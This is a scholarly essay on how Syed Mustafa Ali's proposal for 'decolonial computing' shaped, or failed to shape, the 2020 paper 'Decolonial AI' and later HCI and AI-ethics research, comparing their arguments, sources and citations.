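# Syed Mustafa Ali's influence on the "Decolonial AI" literature

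## Ali's proposal for a decolonial computing, 2013 to 2018

Decolonial computing is a proposal to examine computing from the margins of the world system, focusing on race and geography. Syed Mustafa Ali, a senior lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, proposed it in a 2014 conference paper and a short 2016 essay. In 2020 Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac cited the essay in "Decolonial AI", which became a standard reference for later work on AI and colonialism. How much Ali influenced that later work is hard to tell at a glance, because he took most of his vocabulary from decolonial theorists whom others in the field could also read.

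Ali trained as an engineer, with degrees in electronics and computer science from University College London and in digital electronics from Brunel University. His doctorate at Brunel, finished in 1999, used Martin Heidegger's philosophy to criticise the idea of artificial things emerging from computation. He took up race later. Ali (2012), in *Race*, compared the cyberneticist Gregory Bateson's concept of information with the philosopher Charles W. Mills's concept of race, and found a connection to Immanuel Kant in both. (Ali dates the essay to 2013, the year of the journal volume.) Bateson had defined information as a difference that makes a difference, and Ali's subtitle describes race the same way.

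The 2014 paper *Towards a Decolonial Computing* gave the project its name. It soon had at least a few readers outside computer ethics. That November, Alex Gil (2014) sent a link to a mailing list for digital humanists, and two of them replied with interest.

### The borrowed terms

Ali wrote *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (2016) for the student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, so he defines his basic terms. He describes colonialism as a power from one territory ruling and exploiting another territory and its people. For its modern history he follows the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who described a single capitalist world system that began to form with Columbus's voyages of 1492. Wallerstein divided this system into a dominant core and a subordinated periphery. Ali also cites a figure from the literary scholar Ania Loomba that European colonies and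 former colonies covered 84.6 per cent of the world's land by the 1930s.

Most of the remaining colonies had won independence by the end of the 1960s. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the word coloniality for the patterns of power, knowledge and racial hierarchy that outlast formal colonial rule. Ramón Grosfoguel, another decolonial theorist, holds that race organises these patterns and ties together economic, sexual, spiritual and other hierarchies, none of which reduces to race. In *Decolonising Computing?*, a 2020 talk for Black History Month, Ali compared these hierarchies to a ball of tangled string, in which pulling one strand moves the others.

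Ali's own proposal relies mainly on two terms from Walter Mignolo and Madina Tlostanova, the geo-politics and body-politics of knowledge. The first concerns where knowledge is made, and the second concerns who makes it, including how that person is racially marked. Both terms are meant to challenge thinkers who claim to speak from no particular position. Mignolo's alternative is pluriversality, the view that many ways of knowing should coexist without one universal standard.

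Ali took these ideas from others and credits each one to its source. He applied them to computing and drew more heavily on Charles Mills than the Latin American theorists had. A later paper on AI that uses the word "coloniality" may well have taken it directly from Quijano rather than from Ali.

### From modernity to computing

In the 2016 essay, Ali argues in three steps that computing is "necessarily colonial insofar as it is modern". First, he holds that Europe became modern through colonialism, by taking land, labour and knowledge from elsewhere, so there is "no modernity without colonialism". Second, modernity and the empires' ways of knowing outlasted the empires themselves, and people went on building those ways of knowing, above all the habit of sorting the world into categories and ranks, into practices and technologies. Third, computing is modern. Ali draws on Heidegger, who saw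 the cybernetics of the 1950s as the culmination of a Western understanding of being in which everything, including humans, becomes stock waiting to be used.

Ali was answering a milder claim in Dourish and Mainwaring's *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse* (2012). The paper compares the laboratories of ubiquitous computing, or ubicomp, the research programme that puts computers into everyday objects and places, with the botanical gardens at Kew in London. In 1876 Kew sponsored the smuggling of rubber seeds out of Brazil, and its botanists then worked out how to grow and tap the trees in British colonies in Asia. Latin America produced 98 per cent of the world's rubber at the start of the twentieth century, but by 1919, 99 per cent came from Southeast Asia. The paper argues that Kew and the laboratories share five assumptions: knowledge sits at the centre and should travel outwards; experts should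 bring progress to others on their behalf; a scheme that works in one place will work anywhere; numbers are the best way to compare places; and the centre's present is everyone else's future.

Ali accepts all this but thinks it too weak. He says computing is "colonial through and through", rather than merely having a colonial impulse. He also objects that the problem extends well beyond ubicomp, though Dourish and Mainwaring had already written that the trend was not unique to their field. The bigger difference is that they argue from a resemblance to colonialism that anyone can check in current research practice, whereas Ali argues from computing's historical descent from colonialism.

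A colonial origin does not by itself show that a field is colonial now. Botany grew at Kew in the service of empire, but we would need a further argument to show that a botanist who names a plant today is doing colonial work. The same inference would also make antibiotics colonial, along with the nation states that the independence movements founded, because they are modern too. If being modern is enough to make a thing colonial, calling computing colonial does not distinguish it from anything else modern.

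The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step, the survival of colonial ways of knowing inside particular technologies, and the essay gives little evidence for it. Ali suggests, for instance, that the "internet of things" (networked everyday devices) has a historical foundation in an earlier one, the imperial network of land, resources and enslaved people whom colonisers treated as objects. The parallel is striking, but he does not show the historical steps that connect the two.

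Ali has since added some history and softened his claim. In the 2020 talk he places Charles Babbage's calculating engines against the background of British imperialism, Alan Turing's code-breaking against the Second World War, and the early internet against the Cold War. This context does not establish causation, and Ali says in the talk that he has no definitive answer. In *Decolonising computing?*, Ali (2021) restates his earlier argument more tentatively, writing that computing "might" still bear "legacy systemic" traces of colonialism.

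In *Decolonising Computing (?)*, a later, undated talk, Ali says that if the relationship between computing and colonialism is historically contingent, the two can in principle be separated, although he still finds a "relentless colonising logic" in the dominant form of computing today. This is his clearest concession that the two may be separable. His proposal depends on it, because if computing were necessarily colonial, nobody could build a decolonial system and there would be little point in asking designers to try. The 2016 essay had already allowed for this possibility, with an awkward phrase about something "essential, albeit historically-essential" in computing.

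### The quarrel with postcolonial computing

Dourish and Mainwaring were working within postcolonial computing, a line of research dating from about 2010 that uses postcolonial theory to study culture and power in the design of technology. *Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010) set out its programme, and an essay on decolonial data research published by Biennale Warszawa traces the whole linking of computing with colonialism to that paper. One of the paper's cases concerns a health charity that wanted to sell household water filters in rural India. The villagers mostly complained about too much fluoride, which the filters could not remove, but the charity kept its filter and looked for people whose needs it suited.

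Ali grants that such work is useful. His objections, some stronger than others, are that it relies on European theory, plays down economics, and leaves out race and reparations.

The economic objection is the weakest. Ali takes it from general criticism of postcolonial theory, and it does not fit these authors well. Irani and colleagues make "uneven economic relations" one of their four themes, and describe how Apple used its economic strength to have a Brazilian firm's legal copy of the Macintosh recast as piracy. In *Postcolonial Computing*, Philip, Irani and Dourish (2012) also discuss the women who assemble cheap laptops and the toxic chemicals used in making chips.

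Ali has a point when he says that postcolonial theorists end up with a "Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism" because they build on Michel Foucault, Jacques Lacan and Jacques Derrida. Philip and colleagues do take their notion of "tactics" partly from Foucault. But Ali's own argument relies on Heidegger at the step where it introduces computing, so the same objection applies to him unless he can explain why Heidegger is exempt.

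Ali is strongest on race. Dourish and Mainwaring do not discuss it. Philip and colleagues quote an American business analyst who thinks her Indian colleagues are good at mathematics but short on judgement. They note that this is a stereotype about Asians, but then treat it as a mistaken idea about national culture rather than about race. In *Decolonizing Information Narratives*, Ali (2017) adds a historical reason for the gap. Dourish and Mainwaring model colonialism on the British Empire of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so they overlook the earlier Spanish and Portuguese empires in which, he argues, the idea of race took shape.

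Ali's point about reparations follows from his point about race. Dourish and Mainwaring had written of "our ongoing responsibilities for what we built yesterday", and Ali asks who "we" are, since the descendants of colonisers and of the colonised do not carry the same responsibilities. He did not say in 2016 what computing might owe, or to whom, but the later talk mentions redistributing wealth, land and technical infrastructure.

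Ali also disagrees with Dourish and Mainwaring about the language of centre and periphery, though he does not discuss this in the essay. They advise researchers to give up that language because it makes the centre look more important than it is. The iPhone may be "designed by Apple in California", but factory workers and users all over the world have shaped it too. Ali's framework depends on the language of centre and periphery. The two positions may be less opposed than they look, since one can deny that good ideas come only from California and still hold that money and authority are concentrated there.

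### The body without a race

Ali's best case that present-day computing has a colonial character is about bodies. He starts from Dilan Mahendran's 2011 dissertation on race and computation. Mahendran argued that Turing's digital computer takes to an extreme the old European ideal of a mind free of its body, while racial thinking confines some people to their bodies. By the time Ali wrote, however, many designers had abandoned the idea of a disembodied mind. Dourish had made the body central to computing in a 2001 book, and ubiquitous computing included many wearable and gesture-controlled devices.

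For Ali, this moved the problem without solving it, because the body in these designs is still an abstraction without race, or "de-raced", as he calls it. The people who de-race it tend to be white men in the Global North, and they present the result as the human body in general. Their picture of society also leaves out race, showing people meeting as equals. Here Ali draws on Charles Mills, who argued that the modern social order has rested on a division between full persons, who are white, and racially marked "sub-persons". A designer who assumes that everyone is already a full person cannot see this hierarchy.

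The essay gives no device as an example. The 2020 talk gives several, including face-tracking software that followed a white woman but not her Black friend, and a soap dispenser that did not respond to dark hands. The designers had assumed, without saying so, that a supposedly general user had light skin. Ali argues that adding the missing people to the data may repair the device and still leave them worse off, if the police then use better face recognition mainly in Black neighbourhoods. This separates his account from a purely technical one, which could blame careless testing without mentioning empire, although it shows the effects of racial hierarchy more directly than it shows a colonial origin. In 2017 he also criticised early discussions of "data colonialism" for leaving out race.

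### Two duties and a shared name

At the end of the 2016 essay, Ali asks anyone who takes up decolonial computing to do two things "at a minimum". First, they should consider their geo-political and body-political position, meaning where and who they are, whenever they design, build or theorise. Second, they should embrace the "decolonial option", Mignolo's term for an ethical and political commitment to put first those at the periphery and their ways of knowing. In practice, this means designing systems with and for those people to weaken the core's power over them.

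A designer can easily fulfil the first duty superficially, by writing a paragraph about being white and working in London and then carrying on as before. Ali does not say what ought to change. The second duty is much more demanding, but he gives no example of a system built that way. He himself calls the proposal "somewhat under-theorised". AI appears only in a list of fields to which the proposal should extend, alongside robotics, hardware and software design, and technology for development.

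Ali invites others to join in while remaining "wary of co-option into the computing mainstream". He does not spell out what co-option would look like, but his remarks on postcolonial theory give an idea. He thought the theory could be captured by a reform project internal to Europe.

Others were soon using the name "decolonial computing" without Ali. In November 2016 the Institute for Public Knowledge at New York University held a colloquium called *Decolonial Computing*, and its programme does not list him. The speakers included Anita Say Chan, Simone Browne, Jack Qiu and Lawrence Liang. Lilly Irani, first author of the 2010 paper on postcolonial computing, also spoke, so it was evidently easier to move between the two schools than Ali's essay suggests. The organisers, Chakravartty and Mara Mills, later published the discussion as *Virtual Roundtable on “Decolonial Computing”* (2018). They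 placed it within a decade of calls, in media studies and the social study of science, to move the history of computing away from Eurocentric analysis. Ali's 2014 paper had been online for two years by the time of the colloquium, so somebody there may have read it, but the name probably arose separately in those other fields.

Ali draws the contrast himself in the 2021 article, where he reads the New York scholars as studying the computing that people do at the periphery, such as Latin American networks that avoid building new centres of their own. He is undecided whether decentring is good in itself. He wants to decentre Europe and the West, and might accept a world with several centres. He agrees that the New York cases show computing can exist without racial capitalism, his term for a capitalism inseparable from racial hierarchy. But he worries that attention to the margins distracts from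 what he calls "taking the war to the core". He describes himself as positioned to do that work, since he lives in the core but is marked as an outsider to it, not least as a Muslim.

His long 2018 chapter on internet governance follows this preference. In it he examines how white authorities in the Global North talk about running the internet, and he objects to offers of "inclusion" that would admit the South to a system still Northern in its design. Here he criticizes the mainstream from within, which fulfills his first duty much more than his second. His examples of actual computing at the periphery are the ones the New York scholars had studied.

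## What "Decolonial AI" took from Ali in 2020

### A blog post and a symposium

In October 2018, less than two years before "Decolonial AI" appeared, its first author wrote in a blog post that a call to decolonise AI was coming and that he felt conflicted about it. Mohamed, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, thought decolonisation might supply critical thinking that AI designers lacked, but noted that they were already working on fairness, transparency and safety without using the word. He quoted Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who insist that decolonisation means returning land and life to indigenous people and "is not a metaphor" for other social improvements. He also worried that talk of decolonising could delay real change.

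Mohamed does not name Ali in the post. He credits his three views of decolonisation to a 2017 book by Jonathan Jansen on South Africa's universities. One is that scholars should stop treating Europe as the point of reference, another is that they should add neglected knowledge to what they already use, and the third is that they should question settled knowledge by asking where it came from and whose interests it serves. All three reappear in the 2020 paper, so its account of what decolonisation means was largely in place before there is any sign that Mohamed had read Ali.

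The second author, Marie-Therese Png, came to the subject through Oxford. According to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*, she was a doctoral student there and had been an intern in DeepMind's ethics group. Aggarwal and Floridi (2020), in *Intercultural Digital Ethics at the OII*, list her among the four organisers of a symposium at Exeter College on 10 December 2019. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Intercultural Digital Ethics Symposium* (2019) announced a keynote on decolonising AI and sessions on digital labour and on "ethics dumping", the export of harmful practices to places with weaker protections. Both session topics became part of the paper, which was submitted five weeks after the symposium and came out in July 2020 in a special issue that grew from the event. RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021) ranks the paper 87th on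 Altmetric's list of the most discussed research of 2020.

### The paper's argument

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) starts from data colonialism, the thesis associated with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias that capturing human life as data is a new form of colonial appropriation. It extends this thesis to algorithms, using the term "algorithmic coloniality" for colonial patterns of power that work through algorithms and the AI industry, for example by affecting who gets resources or by creating new markets for cheap labour.

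"Decolonial AI" distinguishes three forms of algorithmic coloniality and gives cases of each, which it calls "sites of coloniality". In algorithmic oppression, automated systems keep one social group below another. Its site is automated decision-making in areas such as policing and welfare. In algorithmic exploitation, the AI industry takes unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. Its sites are "ghost work", the low-paid labelling of training data, and the beta-testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power in a few hands. Its sites are AI governance and AI for international development.

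The evidence for these varies in quality. On governance, the paper cites a clear case, the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that did not reflect their priorities. The main case of beta-testing is weaker. The paper reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. That order fits Nigeria, but Kenya voted nine months after Donald Trump's election and more than a year after Britain's Brexit referendum.

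"Decolonial AI" then proposes three tactics. AI researchers should adopt a critical technical practice, Philip Agre's name for technical work whose practitioners also question its hidden assumptions. They should practise "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. And they should help build political communities that can shape or reject AI systems, partly by supporting groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba.

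### Two citations in two lists

"Decolonial AI" cites Ali's 2016 essay twice, each time in a list of works. Both citations appear in the same places in the preprint, posted on 8 July 2020, and in the version the journal published four days later. The only difference between the lists is that the preprint's second list includes one more article by Quijano.

The earlier citation comes in section 1.2, where "Decolonial AI" mentions "established research in post-colonial and decolonial computing", citing Irani and colleagues, Dourish and Mainwaring, and Ali. Only Ali's work is decolonial, so he is presumably the reason the phrase includes that word. This influence is real but small. The phrase is also a slightly odd description of his work, because Ali had called decolonial computing "a very recent proposal at the fringes" and had spent much of the essay explaining why it was different from postcolonial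 computing.

The later citation is at the start of section 4, on tactics. "Decolonial AI" describes its five sites as expressions of the coloniality of power, citing Quijano and other decolonial theorists, and of "technological power", citing Paola Ricaurte, Couldry and Mejias, and Ali. Ali's essay has no theory by that name. The phrase is closer to Ricaurte's model of "the coloniality of technological power", which the paper had already described.

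Neither sentence describes Ali's argument, and a reader could not learn from the paper that he had written about race. His essay is one of roughly 180 works in the reference list. The paper cites Ricaurte eight times and Couldry and Mejias seven times, and it explains their views.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics* (Aggarwal, 2020) makes the connection sound stronger. It presents "Decolonial AI" as "building on prior work on decoloniality and information technology" and names Ali first, ahead of Irani and colleagues and Couldry and Mejias. Aggarwal had organised the symposium with Png and may have known more about the authors' reading than the citations show, but this is an editor's one-sentence summary. The authors themselves say that they "build upon" data colonialism, but never that they build upon Ali's work.

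### Idea by idea

Citations can understate a debt, so it is worth comparing what the two works actually contain.

| Idea | Ali's essay | "Decolonial AI" | Credit given in "Decolonial AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloniality | Starting point | Starting point | Quijano and other shared theorists |
| Core and periphery | Regions of a racial world order | Regions, but also companies and consumers | Dependency theory |
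| Pluriversality | Displaces Western universals | Mostly adds to existing knowledge | Mignolo, a shared source, and others |
| Race | Organises the world system | One hierarchy among several | Writers other than Ali |
| Reparations | Missing from postcolonial computing | Left out | None |
| Religion | Inseparable from race | Left out | None |
| Embodiment | Main case against current design | Examples without the concept | Studies of particular systems |
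| Practitioners' duties | Two minimum duties | Three tactics | Agre and others |
| Who makes technology, and where | Defining question | Closing question | None |

The first three ideas are the most likely to remind a reader of Ali, but they are the weakest evidence of his influence, because the reference lists suggest that Mohamed and colleagues read the theorists for themselves. Ali discusses Quijano but lists no work by him, whereas Mohamed and colleagues list two of his articles. One appeared in the same 2007 issue of *Cultural Studies* as the pieces they cite by Mignolo and Nelson Maldonado-Torres. Ali cites Mignolo's piece too, but from a 2010 book, so Mohamed and colleagues were probably working from the journal issue rather than from Ali's bibliography.

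Mohamed and colleagues also use the shared ideas differently from Ali. For Ali, the core is the Global North, and race helps determine who counts as fully belonging to it. Mohamed and colleagues prefer "metropole", a term taken from work on dependency theory, and suggest that technology companies are metropoles too, with consumers at the periphery. On that definition, a well-paid lawyer in London is peripheral to Google. This may fairly describe Google's power, but it has little to do with empire. "Decolonial AI" does warn that pairs like metropole and periphery can oversimplify people's lives, which Ali's essay does not.

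It is harder to say whether "Decolonial AI" took its treatment of race from Ali. His complaint that postcolonial computing ignored race does not apply to the paper, which discusses African-American patients, Māori families and facial recognition that fails on Black faces. But its sources on race are people such as Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble. It cites neither Charles Mills, on whom Ali relied most for his account of race, nor Ramón Grosfoguel. The paper also gives race a smaller role than Ali does. He follows the decolonial theorists in saying that race, rather than capital, is the organising principle of the modern world, while the paper places racial capitalism alongside class inequality and patriarchy.

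The clearest omission from "Decolonial AI" is Ali's argument about the supposedly universal body. The paper mentions airport scanners that flag transgender passengers for security checks, as well as the facial recognition failures, but does not use the argument Ali meant to explain such cases.

"Decolonial AI" leaves out religion altogether. Ali had argued that ideas of race and religion developed together in the colonial encounter, and that anyone studying race in computing should therefore study religion too. The special issue in which "Decolonial AI" appeared did cover religion, in a paper on Islamic digital ethics.

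"Decolonial AI" also omits reparations, which is more striking because Mohamed's 2018 post quoted Tuck and Yang's demand for the return of land. The 2020 paper doesn't cite them. It defines decolonisation as work "concerned with the restoration of land and life", but then says its own concern is "structural" decolonisation, meaning changes to knowledge, institutions and culture. It calls for ways to contest and redress the harm that algorithms do, but doesn't address what the beneficiaries of colonialism owe.

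Two passages sound more like Ali. In one, "Decolonial AI" revises Jansen's third view, the questioning of settled knowledge, by asking scientists to examine their practice "from the margins" and to put the needs of marginalised people at the centre of design. Neither request is in the 2018 post, and together they come close to Ali's definition of decolonial computing and his second duty, to design with and for people at the periphery. But the paper cites a 2016 chapter by McDowell and Chinchilla on working with communities.

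The other passage is in the conclusion, where the authors hope that decolonial theory will help practitioners "to question who is developing AI and where". Ali had described his project as "interrogating who is doing computing, where they are doing it", and what computing therefore means. This is the closest match in wording between the two works. Both questions go back to Mignolo and Tlostanova, but Ali had applied them to computing, and the authors had certainly seen his essay by then. They probably got the question from him.

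Mohamed's 2018 post weakens that conclusion. He opens it by saying that AI is confined to "restricted geographies and people", which already combines who and where. Nothing in the post suggests that he knew Ali's work. Ali may have helped to make the question more precise, but Mohamed could have arrived at it without him.

### From a critique to a method

The two works differ most in purpose. Ali criticises computing as a whole, whereas Mohamed and colleagues offer AI developers a method of foresight that uses patterns from colonial history to anticipate how current choices could cause harm later.

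"Decolonial AI" avoids the worst problem in Ali's argument because it needs to show only that particular uses of AI continue colonial patterns, and can leave open whether AI is colonial in itself. It even suggests that AI could be a "decolonising tool", and cites a study that used AI to look for disparities in medical care by race, gender and type of insurance.

Their alternative also has problems. "Decolonial AI" defines a site of coloniality as a case of structural inequality that "can be contextualised historically" as continuing colonialism, but almost any inequality would fit that definition if one went back far enough. For example, the paper connects nineteenth-century medical experiments on enslaved women to the Tuskegee syphilis study and then to predictive policing in New Orleans. Black Americans suffered in all three cases, but the paper does not show how one practice led to the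 next. Ali's parallel between the internet of things and empire had the same gap.

The claim to foresight is also untested. The five sites were known problems by 2020, and "Decolonial AI" describes them from existing reports. It does not predict a harm that nobody had noticed, or compare its method with an ordinary risk assessment. So far the method is a list of good questions, such as why Cambridge Analytica became an international scandal only after Western democracies were affected.

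"Decolonial AI" draws on Agre to turn the questions into a way of working. Agre was an AI researcher who published an essay in 1997 on what he had learned from trying to reform the field. In a critical technical practice, as the paper describes it, the same person writes new algorithms and criticises the assumptions behind them. The paper says that decolonial AI rests on a "self-reflexive approach" and that this is "exactly" what Agre developed. Ali's first duty, to consider where and who you are when you design something, also involves self-reflection. But the paper credits Agre, whose version is easier for a working developer to accept because it assumes that the developer will go on building AI. His version is also less specific. An engineer can ask what a model assumes about its data without asking whether being white and living in London has anything to do with those assumptions. "Decolonial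 AI" aims to add decolonial theory to Agre's approach to address such omissions, but unlike Ali, it does not require engineers to consider their own position.

"Decolonial AI" applies the result to fairness and safety, neither of which Ali's essay covers. Researchers on algorithmic fairness try to define mathematically when a system treats groups of people fairly. The paper points out that a system can satisfy such a definition and still discriminate, since the choice of definition is partly political, and it uses Quijano's work to ask whom the usual definitions protect. It then recommends technical work that uses causal models or human feedback to take more account of context, and one of the papers it cites for this is by Isaac, one of its own authors. This research is useful, but it could have been done without the concept of coloniality.

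On safety, "Decolonial AI" takes up the specification problem, the gap between what people want an AI system to do and what it does. Closing the gap requires somebody to decide what people want. The paper asks whose values the system should follow and who has the power to put them there, and it calls on researchers to consider "social safety" together with technical safety. This is probably its most useful addition to the technical field, because a system could do exactly what its designers want and still serve everyone else badly. The paper leaves open how to choose between people whose values conflict.

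### Ghost work under both accounts

Ghost work shows how much the two approaches can differ in practice. Mohamed and colleagues call it "a complicated scenario" because the people who label data for AI systems gain income and flexible work, but their pay is very low and their conditions get little attention. They add to this familiar complaint that colonial rule still affects how countries regulate labour, and that companies can send work to places where the inequalities left by empire make it cheap. As partial evidence, they note that many ghost workers live in former colonies. Yet the newspaper report they cite on poor workers is about China, where cheap labour supports the country's own AI industry, so a division between former empires and former colonies does not cover every case. They propose no specific remedy for ghost work, though elsewhere they support legal protection against exploitative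 data practices.

Ali's essay does not discuss data labelling, so this example is a reconstruction from his two duties. Suppose a team in London pays people in Nairobi to mark online comments as abusive or harmless. Under the first duty, the team would have to consider its own position. Its members wrote the definition of abuse that the workers have to apply. When a worker disagrees, the team records a mistake, even though the worker may know much better what counts as an insult in Kenya. Higher pay would be welcome, but the team would still control what the system learns.

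Under the second duty, the team would have to design the system with and for people in Nairobi, using their understanding of abuse and reducing London's power over them. The workers might write the categories and own the resulting data, or they might reject the system altogether. In their discussion of international development, Mohamed and colleagues recommend developing systems jointly with communities, but they do not extend this recommendation to the people who label the data.

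The second duty would be hard to carry out. Some workers might want prompt payment and shorter shifts, and have no interest in redesigning a filter for a company in London. Others might disagree about what counts as abuse, and Ali does not say who should speak for them. Mohamed and colleagues at least recognise the danger of "speaking for the oppressed". A labour inspector could also act now on their complaints about pay and conditions, whereas the team in London would first have to work out whom to ask.

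## How later AI ethics and fairness research has used Ali's work, 2020 to 2026

Later scholars have changed Ali's ideas most on the question of who should speak for people at the periphery, which he did not answer. These scholars work in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and design technology, and were not writing about AI. In AI ethics, authors writing at length about colonialism have cited "Decolonial AI" but not Ali.

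### Ali's ideas in African and Arab design research

*Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI* (Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues, 2021) takes decolonial computing as its "departure point", credits Ali with the term, and quotes his question about who is doing computing and where. Its six authors worked in Egypt, Britain, Nigeria and Namibia, and they write about two research communities, AfriCHI and ArabHCI. AfriCHI's founders thought African researchers were under-represented in the field and wanted them to be able to work in their own ways. ArabHCI began partly as a response to Western researchers' habit of using Arabs as case studies.

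They also cite Ali for the geo-politics and body-politics of knowledge, although he had credited both terms to Mignolo and Tlostanova. This suggests that the authors met these ideas through him, so it is better evidence of his influence than the word "coloniality" would be. His two minimum duties also appear in the first two of three strategies they draw from the literature. Designers should "at the very least" reflect on their origins and ways of knowing, and advance computing from the perspective of people at the periphery. The third strategy, adapting technology to local systems, comes from other writers.

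Lazem and colleagues supply some evidence that Ali's essay lacked. They report an analysis of 306 papers from the main HCI conference between 2013 and 2016, which found that authors who had studied non-Western places had to describe the setting in more detail. Their titles also followed a different pattern, apparently naming the nationality of the people studied where a paper about Westerners could just say "users". Ali had said that Western designers present themselves as speaking from nowhere in particular, and this analysis offers a way to measure that.

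The main change Lazem and colleagues make to Ali's account is to divide the periphery. They argue that any local community has its own core and periphery, so a designer who hands power to "the community" may be handing it to the people who already run it. Women, for instance, could lose the chance to use a technology that would have helped them. Ali's second duty, to put those at the periphery first, works only if they broadly want the same thing. Lazem and colleagues make the duty more realistic but harder to fulfil, because the designer now has to find out who is powerful within each village as well as between London and Nairobi.

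They are also less critical of existing computing than Ali. They say that no method is colonising in itself and that whether it colonises depends on who applies it, where, and to whom, and they are willing to use Western methods where these suit the people concerned. They keep Ali's question but drop his claim that computing as a whole is colonial, which seems a good choice given how little evidence he had for it.

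Lazem and colleagues repeat Ali's complaint that postcolonial computing is a "Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism", but they find it hard to draw a firm line between postcolonial and decolonial computing, and they also rely on Dourish and Mainwaring. They care more about whether local people share power over the research or merely serve as its subjects. By that standard, a project inspired by Foucault could do better than one inspired by Mignolo.

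They still include race and reparations, unlike "Decolonial AI", which left reparations out. But they explain the point as a need to "reflect and act on" the effects of past computing, which is much vaguer than owing someone money or land.

Ali probably changed very little about what these communities do. AfriCHI held its first conference in 2016, the year his essay came out, and its organisers were already using the word "decolonisation". At the conferences, community elders presented their own designs, some workshops had interpreters for local languages, and panels sat in circles so that nobody was marked out as the expert. These are the sort of practical examples missing from Ali's essay, but they came from African researchers who had their own reasons. Lazem and colleagues say they are using decolonisation as a lens to look back on this work, so Ali helped them describe it after the fact.

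The authors surveyed members of both communities and found that the term "decolonisation" was not in general use. They know of no corresponding word in the main Arab or African languages. Arabic has a phrase for ending colonial rule, so they presumably mean the wider academic sense. They worry that researchers in Namibia or Egypt will have to adopt a word from Western universities before anyone listens to them about local knowledge. They call this a terminology paradox, and they also describe an ethical paradox and a paradox of "micro-colonisation". Ali's vocabulary is open to the same objection, since he developed it in Britain and published it in English, though much of it began in Latin America.

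### An entry in a history of the field

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, use Ali's work much less. Their article is a history of attempts to connect data and computing with colonialism, and it covers Ali in two sentences. They call decolonial computing an early application of the framework of colonialism to digital technologies, explain that it treats computing as modern and therefore colonial, and quote his question about who and where. They list only his 2016 essay, and none of their own argument depends on it.

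The entry still helps Ali, because it places him before data colonialism in the history and correctly reports what he argued, which "Decolonial AI" had not done. But Couldry and Mejias also note, in a parenthesis, that feminists writing about technology had already asked who was doing it. If so, a later paper that asks "who builds AI, and where?" could have taken at least half of that question from feminist work, and its wording alone is weaker evidence of Ali's influence than it looks.

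About a page later, Couldry and Mejias give "Decolonial AI" its own entry, describing it as an effort to reform the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI. They do not link it to Ali, although Aggarwal had presented it as building on his work. They had reason to trace such influences, since they were writing a genealogy, but they portray a field in which people from "disparate camps" reached similar conclusions in different terms, without talking to each other much. They include themselves, and say that they discovered some of the earlier authors only after publishing their 2019 book.

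They also devote a section to racism, the subject that Ali had found missing from early discussions of data colonialism. They introduce it through recent American work, first Yarden Katz's book on AI and whiteness, then Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, whose influence they call enormous. "Decolonial AI" and many others were drawing on these writers anyway, so there is little reason to read the section as a reply to Ali.

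### Citing "Decolonial AI" without Ali

Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, cover much of the same ground as Ali but do not cite him. Their title comes from Quijano, whose "colonial matrix of power" has four connected parts: control of the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They use it to argue that AI depends on a colonial supply chain, an unequal division of labour, and Western knowledge presented as universal.

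Muldoon and Wu's strongest example resembles the imaginary London team that pays people in Nairobi to label comments. OpenAI had outsourced that kind of work to Kenya through Sama, a San Francisco firm. The workers spent nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them. They earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Muldoon and Wu connect this to Quijano's account of colonial labour, in which white people received wages and positions of authority while others were forced into slavery and serfdom.

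They therefore treat race as central, as Ali wanted, and they took this approach from Quijano. Their discussion of labour covers pay, contracts and psychological harm, but not who decided what to label toxic or whether a Kenyan reader would have agreed. Ali might have raised these questions.

Muldoon and Wu describe themselves as researchers in Australian and British institutions whose education was shaped by colonial structures, which is more or less what Ali's first duty requires. But such statements had become common in several fields by 2023, and Lazem and colleagues trace the call for them in HCI to other authors as well as Ali. Muldoon and Wu's statement fulfils the duty only superficially, because it is two sentences long and their argument would be the same without it.

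Muldoon and Wu make fairly little use of "Decolonial AI" too. They borrow its phrase "algorithmic coloniality" and its warning against sorting everyone into oppressors and oppressed, but they take most of their theory from Quijano and Mignolo. So even if Ali shaped the 2020 paper, very little of his thinking could have reached Muldoon and Wu through it.

*Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?* (2021), by the South African scholar Rachel Adams, lists "Decolonial AI" and Mohamed's 2018 blog post among its references, along with Quijano, Mignolo and two articles by Ramón Grosfoguel, but does not list Ali. Many of her other sources are African, including Achille Mbembe, Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o and Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni. She also lists a 1916 report on giving an early intelligence test to African children and a 1943 book called *African Intelligence*. Records like these connect empire to artificial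 intelligence more directly than Ali's argument that whatever is modern is colonial, because they concern the idea of intelligence itself.

Adams also warns that reformers may absorb decolonial ideas and remove what is radical in them. This closely resembles the wariness of co-option that Ali expressed in 2016, but it could easily have come from Tuck and Yang, whom Adams lists and who object to co-option when they criticise the use of decolonisation as a metaphor.

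Muldoon and Wu cite "Ali, 2014" in a passage on AI's supply chain, referring to S. H. Ali's work on rare earth mining to support a point about toxic waste in China. Because Syed Mustafa Ali published *Towards a Decolonial Computing* in the same year, a search by surname and year would wrongly count this as a citation of his work. The London School of Economics catalogue could cause a similar error because it lists Couldry's co-author Ulises Mejias as "Ali Mejias, Ulises".

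### Similar arguments from other sources

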